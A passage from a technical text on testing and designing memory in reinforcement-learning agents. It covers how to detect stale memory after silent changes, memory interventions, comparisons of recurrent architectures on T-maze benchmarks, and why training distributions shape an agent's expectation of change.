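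The missing control is an agent that doesn't need memory. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls an environment "memory improvable" if an agent does better when its observations contain more of the state and other factors stay roughly equal. In the paper's example, a five-by-five game of Battleship, one agent sees only whether its last shot hit, which gives a floor. Another sees a grid of all its past hits and misses, which is what an agent with perfect memory would know. A third also sees the ships, which gives an upper limit that even perfect memory may not reach.

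For Color-Cubes, showing the agent the latest coloured map at every step would be equivalent to giving it perfect memory. If the same network, with the same training budget, still scored zero, the problem would be in learning to navigate or in the rewards. If it scored close to 1, the original zeros would suggest a memory failure. The tester has to measure this score, because more information does not always help in practice. In several continuous control tasks, Tao and colleagues found that recurrent agents with some features hidden did better than memoryless agents that saw everything. Changing the number of parallel copies of an environment from 64 to 256 also altered their results, even though the total number of training steps was the same.

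### Making the change silent

Color-Cubes does not test the hardest case, an unannounced change. Shchendrigin and colleagues write that "the world state may change without notice", so an agent with outdated memory could arrive at an empty cell. But in the rules they give, every teleport in Medium and Extreme modes triggers an update.

A few changes to the rules would add one:

- Any cube can move, including the target, and a move does not trigger an update.
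- The agent sees colours and positions once, at the start. Later it sees only its own cell and the four cells next to it.
- A new target comes with a colour but no position.
- In half of the test episodes exactly one cube moves, at a random step and out of the agent's sight. In the other half nothing moves.

The tester also has to vary how long the change stays hidden. Moving the cube just before the agent arrives tests how the agent reacts to an empty cell. Moving it earlier also tests whether the agent's confidence has fallen in the meantime.

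In this version, the remembered cell is still the best place to look, as in the earlier example with 64 cells, so walking there is not a mistake. The agent's behaviour can show whether its memory is stale only once it finds that cell empty. For the same reason, the upper bound on its performance should come from an agent that acts on the ideal belief, which does not include the unseen move either. An agent that sees the whole grid would be an unfair standard.

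A second variant would test partial updates after silent changes. It would start from the opening positions of the worked example, with red as the target. The environment would twice pick blue or green at random and move it to a random free cell before the agent receives one list of positions. With 22 free cells, the possible outcomes are easy to count.

In 21 of the 44 cases, blue and green both move to cells that were empty at the start. The agent sees two cells become empty and two others become occupied, and both ways of matching the old cells to the new ones are equally likely. If blue becomes the target, the tester should expect even an ideal agent to go to the right cell first only 50% of the time.

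In another 21 cases, the same cube moves twice, and the usual inference gives the right answer. In one case, a cube moves away and returns, so the old memory is correct.

In the last case, blue moves from (3, 2) to (2, 1), and green then moves from (5, 5) to (3, 2), which blue has just left. The list contains (1, 4), (2, 1) and (3, 2). Only (5, 5) has dropped out and only (2, 1) is new, so the agent wrongly concludes that green is at (2, 1) and blue has stayed at (3, 2). The list is the same as it would be if only one cube had moved, so an agent that assumes one move at a time would be certain of this false answer. An ideal agent that knew there had been two moves would still prefer that answer, but would give it a 1 in 22 chance of being wrong.

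### What to record

The most direct measure of stale memory is the share of actions that fit the old state. The tester should count only steps at which the right action differs between the old and new states. If the cube's old and new cells are both to the agent's left, a step left is not evidence of stale memory. After a full update, the measure is the share of the counted steps that lead towards the old cell. After a silent change, the count should begin when the agent first observes something that contradicts its memory. From then on, the action that indicates stale memory is a return to the cell that the agent has already found empty.

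The next measure is how many steps the agent takes to recover, again counted from the first contrary evidence. After a full update, an agent has recovered when its actions fit the new state for several steps in a row. After a silent change, it has to find the cube first, so the tester should compare its search with an ideal agent's on the same grid. With the blurry camera from the previous section, the ideal belief took three contrary images to switch, so an agent that also takes three is not slow.

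Some agents never recover, and the average recovery time of those that do leaves them out. If five agents out of ten recover in four steps and the other five never do, that average is four steps, the same as if all ten had recovered in four. A report should therefore state what share of agents failed to recover before time ran out.

Both of these measures favour an agent that forgets constantly, so the tester also needs to count needless revisions, when the agent abandons a correct memory in an unchanged episode. At the blurry camera's error rate, about 96% of unchanged ten-image episodes will include at least one misleading image. An agent that revises its memory after a single contrary image would look quick after real changes, but it would make a needless revision in nearly all of these episodes.

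A matched run makes all these measures more reliable. It uses the same trained agent, starting positions and random numbers, but leaves out the change. If the agent walks to column 2, row 3 in both runs, the walk might reflect habit rather than memory. Comparing the runs also checks that the change was silent. The agent's memory state should be identical in both runs until it observes something different, so any earlier difference means that some signal of the change has leaked.

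Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, used paired runs to measure how recurrent agents respond to small disturbances. Their agents played maze and video games and kept their memory from one episode to the next. In one run of each pair, Li and colleagues slightly disturbed the joint state of agent and environment, then tracked the distance between the two runs. They averaged the logarithm of the ratio of each distance to the one before it. A negative average means the runs converge. For example, the average would be about −0.69 if the distance halved at every step. Over 1,000 steps, trained agents had mostly negative averages and untrained networks had positive ones. When Li and colleagues disturbed the environment or the hidden state during a trained agent's run, the hidden state soon returned to its usual cycle.

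In their experiments, this convergence was a sign of recovery because the task had stayed the same. In a test for stale memory, it can be a sign of failure. If somebody has permanently moved the cube and the agent has found the old cell empty, its memory state should stay different from that of the matched run, where the cube did not move. If the state drifts back towards that of the matched run, the agent may be losing the information that the old cell is empty.

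### Tracing an error to the memory

Suppose the agent receives a full update and still walks to the old cell. It may have failed to store the new position, or stored it but failed to use it. The tester cannot distinguish these faults by behaviour alone, so they have to examine the memory state and alter it.

A tester can decode the agent's state with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the cube's old or new cell from the numbers in the memory. The tester trains the probe on states saved from many episodes and tests it on states from other episodes. The environment has to log the correct cells. For example, one version of *Memory Maze*, a navigation environment, outputs the target's true position alongside the image. If the probe cannot predict the new cell just after the update, the agent probably failed to store it, although the memory could hold it in a form the probe is too simple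 to read.

An agent can evidently keep outdated content in memory without acting on it, so a successful probe for the old cell doesn't show that the content affects behaviour. Shchendrigin and colleagues could decode the previous cue with 99% accuracy from the recurrent state of an agent that mostly followed the new one. Because old and new cues can be correlated, they trained a separate probe for each value of the current cue, and checked that accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the labels. To show that the old content affects behaviour, the tester has to change the memory and see whether the actions change too.

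Park, Kim and colleagues did this with a robot controller in *MemJev* (November 2026). A model with 9 billion parameters receives images from the robot's camera and chooses the next subgoal, such as which cup to lift, and a smaller network with fixed weights carries it out. The larger model receives the last eight frames directly, but information from earlier frames can reach it only through a recurrent state of fixed size. They trained the larger model on questions generated from recorded demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, but the interventions would work on any recurrent agent.

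Park and colleagues tested the model on 16 simulated tasks, with 50 episodes each. The Counting tasks depend on how many times the robot has done something, and the Permanence tasks on where a hidden object is. The Reference tasks require the robot to recall particular objects or events, and the Imitation tasks require it to repeat what it saw in a demonstration. They then changed the recurrent state without retraining the model. The table gives the percentage of episodes that succeeded.

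| Recurrent state | All tasks | Counting | Permanence | Reference | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 57.3 | 67.0 | 49.5 | 65.3 | 47.5 |
| Cleared before each decision and rebuilt from the last eight frames | 26.8 | 16.0 | 39.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Frozen once the robot starts to act | 39.5 | 13.0 | 42.0 | 57.0 | 46.0 |
| Swapped with the state from another episode of the same task | 36.6 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 28.0 | 31.5 |
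| Demonstration video never stored | 33.9 | 68.5 | 21.5 | 35.0 | 10.5 |

The results for individual tasks are more informative than the averages. Freezing the state deliberately produces stale memory, because the robot keeps acting after its record of the episode stops updating. Counting fell from 67.0% to 13.0%, as expected when the robot can no longer update its count. Imitation barely changed, because the frozen state already contained the demonstration the robot needed. Leaving out the demonstration reduced Imitation to 10.5% but did not harm Counting, whose tasks have no demonstration. These opposite results are good evidence that the model uses the state for particular information, and that the interventions do not simply break the model.

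Swapping the agent's state hurt performance on Counting much less than freezing it did. Park and colleagues took the replacement state from the same point in the other episode, when the count was probably similar. A swap is therefore a severe test only if the two episodes differ in the fact the agent has to remember.

Because every condition used the same 800 episodes, Park and colleagues also compared the results episode by episode. With the state cleared, the agent failed 259 episodes that the full model had solved, and solved 18 that the full model had failed. The corresponding numbers were 153 and 14 for freezing, and 187 and 25 for swapping. Each altered condition was run only once, while the full model's 57.3% is an average of three runs, but the full model scored 56.9% in the run used for these comparisons.

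The damage from freezing also grew with time, so a short test would have missed most of it. In nine tasks that begin with a video, the full and frozen models both chose the correct subgoal in at least 94% of decisions while the end of the video was still among the last eight frames. Between 51 and 65 seconds after the video, the full model was right 70.6% of the time, the frozen model 50.6% and the cleared model 30.6%.

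Clearing an agent's memory can exaggerate how much the agent depends on it, since the agent has never had to act without it. A model that Park and colleagues trained without recurrent memory succeeded in 38.2% of episodes, compared with 26.8% for the full model with its memory cleared. More than a third of the apparent loss from clearing therefore came from testing the full model in a condition it hadn't been trained for.

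None of these tasks tests silent change, and in most of them the unaltered memory was useful. Tracing an error in the cube example requires starting the same interventions when the memory becomes wrong. If clearing the state after the update makes the robot do better, the old content was hurting its performance. If freezing the state just before the update makes no difference, the robot probably wasn't storing the update.

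Swapping memory states between two carefully matched episodes is a more decisive test. The episodes differ only in the red cube. In the first, the cube starts at column 2, row 3 and moves to column 4, row 7, and the robot receives the update but still heads for the old cell. In the second, the cube is at column 4, row 7 from the start. The tester then copies the second robot's memory state into the first. If the first robot turns towards column 4, row 7, the error came from its memory. If it carries on towards column 2, row 3, the error lies in the part of the network that turns memory into action. The reverse swap puts the outdated state into the second robot, which had been heading for the correct cell. If that robot now heads for column 2, row 3, the stale memory alone is enough to cause the error.

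## Choosing a memory that can be overwritten

If swapping memory states shows that the robot's memory caused the error, the engineer has to change how the network updates that memory. The available designs differ mainly in how they remove old content. Some networks learn to erase it in response to particular observations. Others let it all fade at a fixed rate, keep it until it drops off the end of a list, or overwrite one storage slot at a time.

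We can compare them using a single number in the memory state. Suppose this number stores the current cue in Endless T-Maze, the chain of corridors from the previous section, as +1 for left and −1 for right, and the agent turns according to its sign. If the agent has stored "left" and now sees "right", the number has to become negative and stay negative until the agent reaches the junction.

### How old content leaves the memory

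An LSTM updates its memory with two gates:

c(t) = f(t) ⊙ c(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ g(t)

Here c is the memory, g is the new content, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component. The forget gate f and the input gate i lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes them at every step from the current observation and its own previous output. In the corridor, f might stay at 0.99 and i at 0, which leaves the old cue at 0.90 after ten steps. When "right" appears, f can drop to 0.01 and i can rise to 1. The component becomes 0.01 × 0.90 − 1, or −0.99, so the new cue replaces the old one in a single step.

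The GRU, a simpler network, uses one gate for both jobs:

h(t) = (1 − z(t)) ⊙ h(t−1) + z(t) ⊙ ĥ(t)

The more new content ĥ a gated recurrent unit (GRU) writes, the more old content it removes. A plain recurrent network (RNN) has no gates and computes h(t) = tanh(W x(t) + U h(t−1)), with the same weights W and U at every step. A strong enough input x can still flip a component of the state h from positive to negative.

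Morad, Liwicki and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Fast and Forgetful Memory*, designed a memory (FFM) whose content always fades:

S(t) = γ ⊙ S(t−1) + x(t)

Training sets the decay factors in γ, and they do not depend on the observation. A gate can keep an unimportant input out of the memory, but no observation can make stored content fade faster.

Suppose a component adds each new cue with strength 1 and keeps 90% of its value per step. If every corridor takes ten steps, the last cue has shrunk to 0.35 by the time the next one arrives. All the earlier cues then add up to at most 0.54, too little to outweigh the new one. But suppose the cue is "left" in two corridors of only two steps each, then "right" in the third. The old traces are 0.66 and 0.81, so with left counted as positive, the sum is 0.66 + 0.81 − 1, or +0.47, and the agent wrongly turns left. Keeping only 70%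 per step would prevent this error, but then just 3% of a cue would remain after a ten-step corridor. This difficulty is not a strict limit, because a real network combines many components with different decay rates.

Morad and colleagues preferred blending to deletion because they suspected that blending is more robust to the bad policy updates common in reinforcement learning. The factors in γ are complex numbers, so each item in their memory rotates at fixed frequencies as it fades, and the rotation indicates how long ago the item arrived.

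In Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM), the factors do depend on the observation. Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Hadamard Memory*, write its update as

M(t) = C(t) ⊙ M(t−1) + U(t), with C(t) = 1 + tanh(θ(t) ⊗ v(x(t)))

U is the new content, and ⊗ makes a matrix out of two vectors. Each factor in C lies between 0, which erases, and 2, which doubles. To stop long products of these factors from exploding or vanishing, the network picks θ at random at every step from a set of learned vectors. Under the assumptions of Le and colleagues, the expected product is then 1. But an average of 1 does not preserve the typical item. If each factor were 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, an item multiplied by five of each would keep only 24% of its strength. The random choice can also give the same cue different factors on different occasions, which may make a precise replacement harder to learn.

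S5, a state-space model, uses the update

z(t) = A z(t−1) + φ(x(t))

The encoder φ can be nonlinear, but the matrix A stays fixed after training, so S5 cannot forget faster when it sees a new cue. In their paper on memoroids, Morad and colleagues place S5 and FFM in the same family of linear recurrent models.

A fixed linear rule can nevertheless follow a changing world. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) analyse such a rule in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*. For a state that normally stays the same, the rule multiplies the old record by 1 − δ and adds δ times the new evidence. They prove that its error rate goes to zero as changes become rarer, if δ also shrinks, but more slowly than the rate of change. With a suitable choice of δ, the error falls as fast as the ideal filter's. In the blurry-camera example, after twenty images pointing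 to cell A, the rule with δ = 0.25 needs three images pointing to cell B before it prefers B, the same number as the ideal belief, while with δ = 0.1 it needs six.

GTrXL, a transformer that Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*, adapted for agents, does not overwrite anything. Each layer keeps a cache of its activations from recent steps and computes

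Y = Attention([M, E])

where M is the cache and E holds the current activations. An old cue leaves the cache after a fixed number of steps, 100 in the Endless T-Maze tests. Until then "left" and "right" are both available, and the agent has to learn to use the more recent one. GTrXL does have gates, but they combine the input and output of a layer at a single step and do not erase anything from the cache.

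The last option is to divide the memory into slots. ALER, which Shchendrigin and colleagues published in October 2026, adds ten slots to an LSTM and updates slot i by

m_i(t) = (1 − w_i(t)) m_i(t−1) + w_i(t) x(t)

The network computes the new content x from the LSTM's state. It compares x with the slots' contents, adds random noise and converts the result into weights w that sum to 1, usually with most of the weight on one slot. Suppose two slots each contain +1, the new content is −1, and the weights are 0.95 and 0.05. The first slot becomes 0.05 × 1 − 0.95, or −0.90, and the second becomes 0.95 × 1 − 0.05, or +0.90. Shchendrigin and colleagues prove that if a slot receives a weight of at least 1 − ε, its distance from the new content shrinks to at most ε times what it was. In this example, the first slot's distance shrinks from 2 to 0.10. The other slots share a weight of at most ε, so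 they change little.

*ELMUR* (Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov, 2026) describes a transformer with memory slots in every layer. The model divides the episode into segments and updates one slot per layer after each segment. It fills empty slots first, then takes the slot with the oldest update and replaces its content m with λ × (new content) + (1 − λ) × m. At λ = 0.5, three such updates leave 12.5% of the original content. A new cue goes to the slot that contains the old cue only if that slot has the oldest update. But ELMUR stores the time of each slot's last update, which an ordinary recurrent state lacks, and uses it when reading.

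### Scores on Endless T-Maze

In January 2026, Shchendrigin and colleagues tested the same five agents as on Color-Cubes. In October they added S5, ALER and the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC), an older design that learns to address, erase and write rows of a memory matrix. The table gives the average success rate over several training runs. An episode succeeds only if every turn is correct.

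| Corridor length | Corridors | No memory | LSTM | GTrXL | FFM | SHM | S5 | DNC | ALER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
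| 10 | 3 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Random, up to 5 | 1 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Random, up to 5 | 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Random, up to 5 | 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
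| Random, up to 5 | 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Random, up to 10 | 1 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Random, up to 10 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Random, up to 10 | 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Random, up to 10 | 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

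Random corridor lengths affected FFM and SHM most. On three corridors with a maximum length of ten, SHM fell from 0.93 to 0.06 and FFM fell from a perfect score to zero. FFM's drop is expected from the arithmetic of fixed decay. The LSTM scored at least 0.98 in all eight random configurations. It did worst with fixed ten-step corridors, where its large standard errors (0.31 for five corridors and 0.17 for ten) suggest that some training runs failed completely while others succeeded.

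Shchendrigin and colleagues also tested agents on mazes that differed from the ones in training. In the January experiments, LSTM agents trained on several corridors of random length succeeded with every number of corridors tested, and those trained on lengths up to five had some success at length ten. FFM could handle more or fewer corridors than in training, but only when their length was fixed. In the October experiments, agents trained on ten corridors of length ten faced ten longer ones. ALER's success rate stayed at 1.00 up to length 30, while the LSTM's fell below 0.5 at length 20 and to zero at length 30.

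Fading memory may not be the only reason for the LSTM's collapse. The agent also observes its relative position, which rises by a thirtieth per step in a corridor of length 30 instead of a tenth, so the LSTM received inputs that did not occur in training. ALER handled the same inputs, but the test cannot show whether this is because its memory lasts longer or because its network is less sensitive to unfamiliar inputs.

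### Is a learned forget gate what matters?

Shchendrigin and colleagues suggested in January that adaptive forgetting may be the key to rewriting memory. The LSTM, which has a learned forget gate, came first in their ranking. FFM, which has a fixed decay, came second, and SHM, which they describe as lacking an explicit forgetting mechanism, came third.

Shchendrigin and colleagues then compared the LSTM with a GRU and a plain RNN, using three, five or ten corridors with a fixed length of 5 or 10. They trained each agent on one combination and tested it on others. The RNN succeeded only in the few cases where FFM and SHM had partly succeeded. The GRU transferred to different numbers of corridors and, to a limited extent, to different lengths. The LSTM transferred best to new lengths. They took the RNN's poor results as evidence for gates in general, and the LSTM's lead over the GRU as evidence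 for adaptive forgetting.

The second inference does not follow, because the GRU also forgets adaptively. Its learned factor 1 − z(t) depends on the input and sets how much of each component survives the step, as a forget gate does. The LSTM's lead must have another cause, such as its separate control over erasing and writing. The RNN's failures are also ambiguous. A network without gates is harder to train to keep information for a long time, so the RNN may have lost the current cue rather than kept the old one. All corridors had a fixed length, so the comparison left out the condition in which FFM's fixed decay fails.

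SHM is a counterexample to the ranking. It has a learned forget gate, since its factors depend on the observation and can fall to zero, yet it did worse than FFM in most configurations. The DNC has a learned erase operation, but it never scored above 0.02 when there was more than one corridor. A learned way to erase is therefore not enough for success.

Adjusting forgetting to the observation isn't necessary either. S5 cannot do this, but it is the only architecture in the table that scores 1.00 in all twelve configurations that require rewriting. Its two lower scores, both 0.80, come from single corridors, where the agent only has to keep a cue. S5 may succeed at rewriting because the agent has two layers with a nonlinear step between them, which would let it overwrite by subtraction. If the first layer supplies the old cue, the second can add the new value minus the old one. For example,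 adding −2 to a stored +1 gives −1 without any forgetting. Nobody has examined the trained S5 agents to see whether they do this.

GTrXL's low scores are weak evidence about rewriting, because it already fails on a single corridor, where it scored between 0.43 and 0.57, close to chance. Parisotto and colleagues found that standard transformers often did no better than a random policy in reinforcement learning. They trained GTrXL for 10 billion steps on a varied set of 3D tasks, where it beat an LSTM, but it was trained for only two million steps in the January tests.

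The other comparisons in the table also reflect differences in training as well as architecture. For Endless T-Maze, Shchendrigin and colleagues searched for good settings for S5 and ALER in October but kept the January settings for the LSTM, GTrXL, FFM and SHM. According to the published settings, S5 and ALER trained for six million steps and the January agents for two million. Even among the January agents, the LSTM had a bonus for trying varied actions that was a hundred times larger than the others', and it updated its weights more often, as on Color-Cubes.

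A better test of the claim would change only the forget gate. One could train two LSTMs with the same settings on corridors of random length, but replace f(t) in one of them with learned constants that do not depend on the observation. If only the standard LSTM succeeded, its forget gate would be the reason.

### Keeping, replacing and transforming

Some revisions need the old content, as with the uncoloured cubes. Shchendrigin and colleagues distinguish these from plain replacement by how an observation changes the action that would be correct if the agent had to decide now. An ordinary corridor step doesn't change that action, so the agent keeps its memory. A new cue for "right" makes right the correct action regardless of what came before, so the agent can replace its memory. An "Invert" symbol swaps left and right, so the agent has to transform the memory it already has.

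Rune T-Maze tests such transformations with symbols, called runes, in a ten-step corridor. The agent sees a cue at the start, then passes runes that may change the cue's meaning. Besides Invert, the runes include one that cancels the next rune, one that repeats the last rune, one that restores the original cue, and one that does nothing. Each rune in a given version of the task appears with probability 0.8.

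Shchendrigin and colleagues also count how many memory states a perfect agent needs. With Invert alone, the agent needs two, because it can just store the turn that is currently correct. If a reset rune may follow, the agent needs four. Suppose the cue was "left" and an Invert rune has made "right" correct. An agent that stores only "right" can't recover the original cue after a reset, since the cue could also have been "right" with no inversion. It has to store both the original cue and the current answer.

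All the architectures went through a search for good settings on this task. The table gives their success rates.

| Runes | States needed | LSTM | GTrXL | FFM | SHM | S5 | DNC | ALER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invert | 2 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Invert, no effect | 2 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Invert, cancel next | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
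| Three Invert, reset | 4 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| Invert, cancel next, repeat last | 10 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

GTrXL scores 0.92 to 1.00, so its failure on Endless T-Maze was not due to a general inability to use later observations to reinterpret a cue. FFM does well when two states are enough but drops to about 0.6 when more are needed, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

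Oddly, the LSTM solved the cancelling rune perfectly but failed to solve Invert alone, probably because it learned a shortcut. The Invert rune appears in 80% of episodes, so an agent that always inverts the cue is right about 80% of the time. The LSTM's average of 0.84, with a standard error of 0.04, is exactly what four training runs at 0.80 and one at 1.00 would produce. With the cancelling rune, an inversion takes effect in only 48% of episodes, so always inverting gives no advantage and the LSTM has to learn what the runes mean. Before interpreting a success rate of 0.8 as partial memory, a tester should check what an agent could score with such a shortcut.

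A harder version has more branches to choose from. With four branches and no runes, ALER and the LSTM both scored 1.00 and S5 scored 0.55. With eight or sixteen branches, no architecture scored above 0.35 in any setting, and ALER scored 0.00 in three of the four and 0.10 in the other. Eight branches require only three bits of memory, and the agents failed even without runes, when they only had to remember the cue. The cause is probably the reward scheme described in the previous section, under which agents lose less reward by not choosing than by guessing.

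Shchendrigin and colleagues also built a maze that the agent sees as pixel images. They gave ALER and the LSTM the same image encoder and training settings, which makes this one of their fairest comparisons. ALER did better in eight of ten versions, but its average was only slightly higher, at 0.70 against 0.66. Its lead was larger in mazes of various sizes without runes, where it scored 0.84 against 0.69. Most of ALER's advantage seems to come from keeping a cue rather than transforming it.

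### What ALER stores

Shchendrigin and colleagues trained probes on ALER's slots and on its LSTM state to find out where it keeps the cue. The mazes had 20 corridors of length 50. Just before the agent wrote a new cue to its slots, a probe on the slots predicted that cue with an accuracy of 0.52, about chance. After one write the accuracy was 0.99, and it stayed between 0.94 and 0.99 along the corridor.

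The cue probably stays in the slots because the agent keeps copying it there from the LSTM, where the probe could read it with an accuracy of 1.00. The cue is unlikely to sit undisturbed in its own slot, since the slot that received most of a write had almost no relation to the cue or to the agent's position. ALER also has to write at every step, because its weights always sum to 1. If fifty writes landed at random among ten slots, a given slot would receive none of them about 0.5% of the time.

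The new cue also did not fully erase the old one. At the junctions, the probe could predict the previous cue from the slots with an accuracy of 0.70, as well as from the LSTM state.

To measure how much the slots contribute, Shchendrigin and colleagues prevented the trained agent from reading them. Its success rate on this maze fell from 0.72 to 0.48. In Rune T-Maze it fell from 1.00 to 0.83 with Invert alone, and to 0.72 with the most demanding set of runes. The slots help, but much of the agent's success comes from its LSTM. Without the slots, the agent still scored 0.48 on 20 corridors of length 50, although the separate LSTM agent had scored zero on ten corridors of length 30. The ALER agents in this experiment had trained on random lengths and without the position input, so better training may account for part of ALER's apparent lead on long corridors. The results varied a lot between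 the three training runs, with a standard error of 0.29 for the score of 0.48.

### Every change in these tests is announced

Every new cue in Endless T-Maze is visible, so an agent can get a perfect score by storing whatever cue appears, without having to work out that its memory is wrong. The runes are visible too. These scores therefore measure whether an agent can revise its memory in response to a visible signal, not whether it can discover that a revision is needed.

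A robot that finds an empty cell has no new position to store. An LSTM could learn to erase the old position when it sees the empty cell, because its forget gate depends on the observation, but none of these tests rewarded it for doing so. A fixed decay weakens every memory with age, even if the robot sees nothing, but the rate is set in training. None of these designs keeps a separate record of how uncertain each stored fact is.

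### Which memory to choose

An LSTM is a sensible first choice. It handled updates at irregular times, it is easy to implement, and its weak results on a few fixed-length mazes seem to come from unreliable training. A GRU is simpler, but it transferred less well to new corridor lengths.

S5 has the best record on rewriting and becomes more attractive as episodes get longer. Programmers usually train an LSTM by cutting long episodes into segments, and according to Morad and colleagues, the learning signal does not cross the cuts. In the January tests the segments were 128 steps long, so an LSTM trained this way would be unlikely to learn that an observation from 500 steps ago matters now. Linear models such as S5 and FFM can process many time steps in parallel, which makes it practical to train them on whole episodes. S5 scored poorly with four branches, however, which is a reason to test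 it on the actual task before choosing it.

Morad and colleagues report that FFM trains nearly a hundred times faster than ordinary recurrent networks. It suits tasks in which updates arrive at regular intervals or old information loses its value at a steady rate. SHM did well in Le and colleagues' experiments, which included long delays between an event and its reward, but it offers no advantage over the LSTM or S5 on Endless T-Maze and Rune T-Maze.

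GTrXL is worth considering when a later observation may change the meaning of an earlier one, because the earlier one is still in its cache. It needs careful tuning and probably a lot of training. ALER did as well as S5 on the runes and better with four branches, but it has more parts to tune. An LSTM trained with the same care is worth trying before ALER, since their results were close in the pixel mazes.

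ELMUR suits facts that have to last a very long time. After training on three segments of ten steps, it succeeded in every test of the classic T-Maze, in corridors of up to a million steps. However, Cherepanov and colleagues used imitation learning from recorded demonstrations instead of reinforcement learning, and in most of their tasks a fact stays true. When they removed the rule that picks the oldest slot, success on a colour-memory task fell from 1.00 to 0.43. Blending old and new content in roughly equal parts made the results unstable. In several other tests on this task they set λ to 0, which means a full memory never changes. A good score in those tests shows that ELMUR can keep a fact but not that it can replace one.

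## Training the memory to expect unannounced change

A memory that can be overwritten is of little use if the information the robot stores never becomes outdated during training. The engineer therefore has to design the training worlds as carefully as the memory.

### Why the training world determines the agent's doubt

The argument is easiest to follow for a network that predicts the next item in a sequence. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, describe training as a loop. The program draws a task τ with probability ψ(τ), generates a sequence x from it, and adjusts the network to reduce its log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to x. Over many rounds, the sequences come from the mixture

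ξ(x) = Σ over τ of ψ(τ) × τ(x)

where τ(x) is the probability of x under task τ. If the network gives x the probability ρ(x), its average log loss exceeds the lowest possible value by the average of log[ξ(x)/ρ(x)]. This excess is never negative, and it is zero only if ρ equals ξ. The best predictor is therefore the mixture itself, and predicting with the mixture is the same as Bayesian inference with the training distribution as the prior.

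If no task in the mixture contains a change, the best predictor assigns change a probability of zero. Like the earlier robot with an assumed hazard rate of zero, it then takes longer to adjust to a change the longer the world has stayed the same.

If every change in training is announced, the agent also has no reason to doubt its memory, because no announcement means no change. *Contextual Control without Memory Growth in a Context-Switching Task* (2026) describes a maze in which the correct goal depends on a context that changes once per episode. The agent sees a token for the current context, so it never has to infer the change.

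The same reasoning applies to agents that learn from reward. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) trained LSTMs on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal Bayesian solutions. But each task stayed fixed throughout its 20-step episode, so the networks had learned behaviour that is ideal only when the task doesn't change.

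Many training set-ups share this property. Li and colleagues describe the usual assumption that a hidden context stays fixed for an extended interaction, and *METTA* (2026), a recent method for agents that adapt to new tasks, keeps one hidden task through several consecutive episodes. Adding more tasks does not solve the problem. Run and Ding (2026) point out in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that a dataset can contain many tasks while each stretch of experience that the model sees at once is consistent from beginning to end. A model trained on such data learns to work out which task it faces, but not to notice that the task has changed.

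### When the argument holds

The argument assumes that some setting of the network's weights produces the best predictor, and that training finds that setting. Genewein and colleagues call these conditions realizability and convergence. Mikulik and colleagues note that a network needs enough capacity to represent every state the ideal solution distinguishes, and that nobody knows how to measure this capacity precisely. A network with too little capacity may lose old information, and a tester could mistake this loss for learned doubt.

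The argument also gives little basis for predicting behavior in situations that rarely occur in training. A robot that has never found an empty cell has learned no response to one, so it may or may not start searching. Training without unannounced changes gives the robot no incentive to learn to revise its memory, but it may still do so.

Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, tested this with small transformers that predict a function's output from a list of examples. In training, each list came from a single function, either linear or quadratic. In the main test, up to 20 linear examples came before up to 20 quadratic ones, and the network had to predict the next quadratic value. The networks adjusted to the change, but the old examples continued to bias them. Predictions got worse with more linear examples and improved with more quadratic ones, although each further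 quadratic example helped less.

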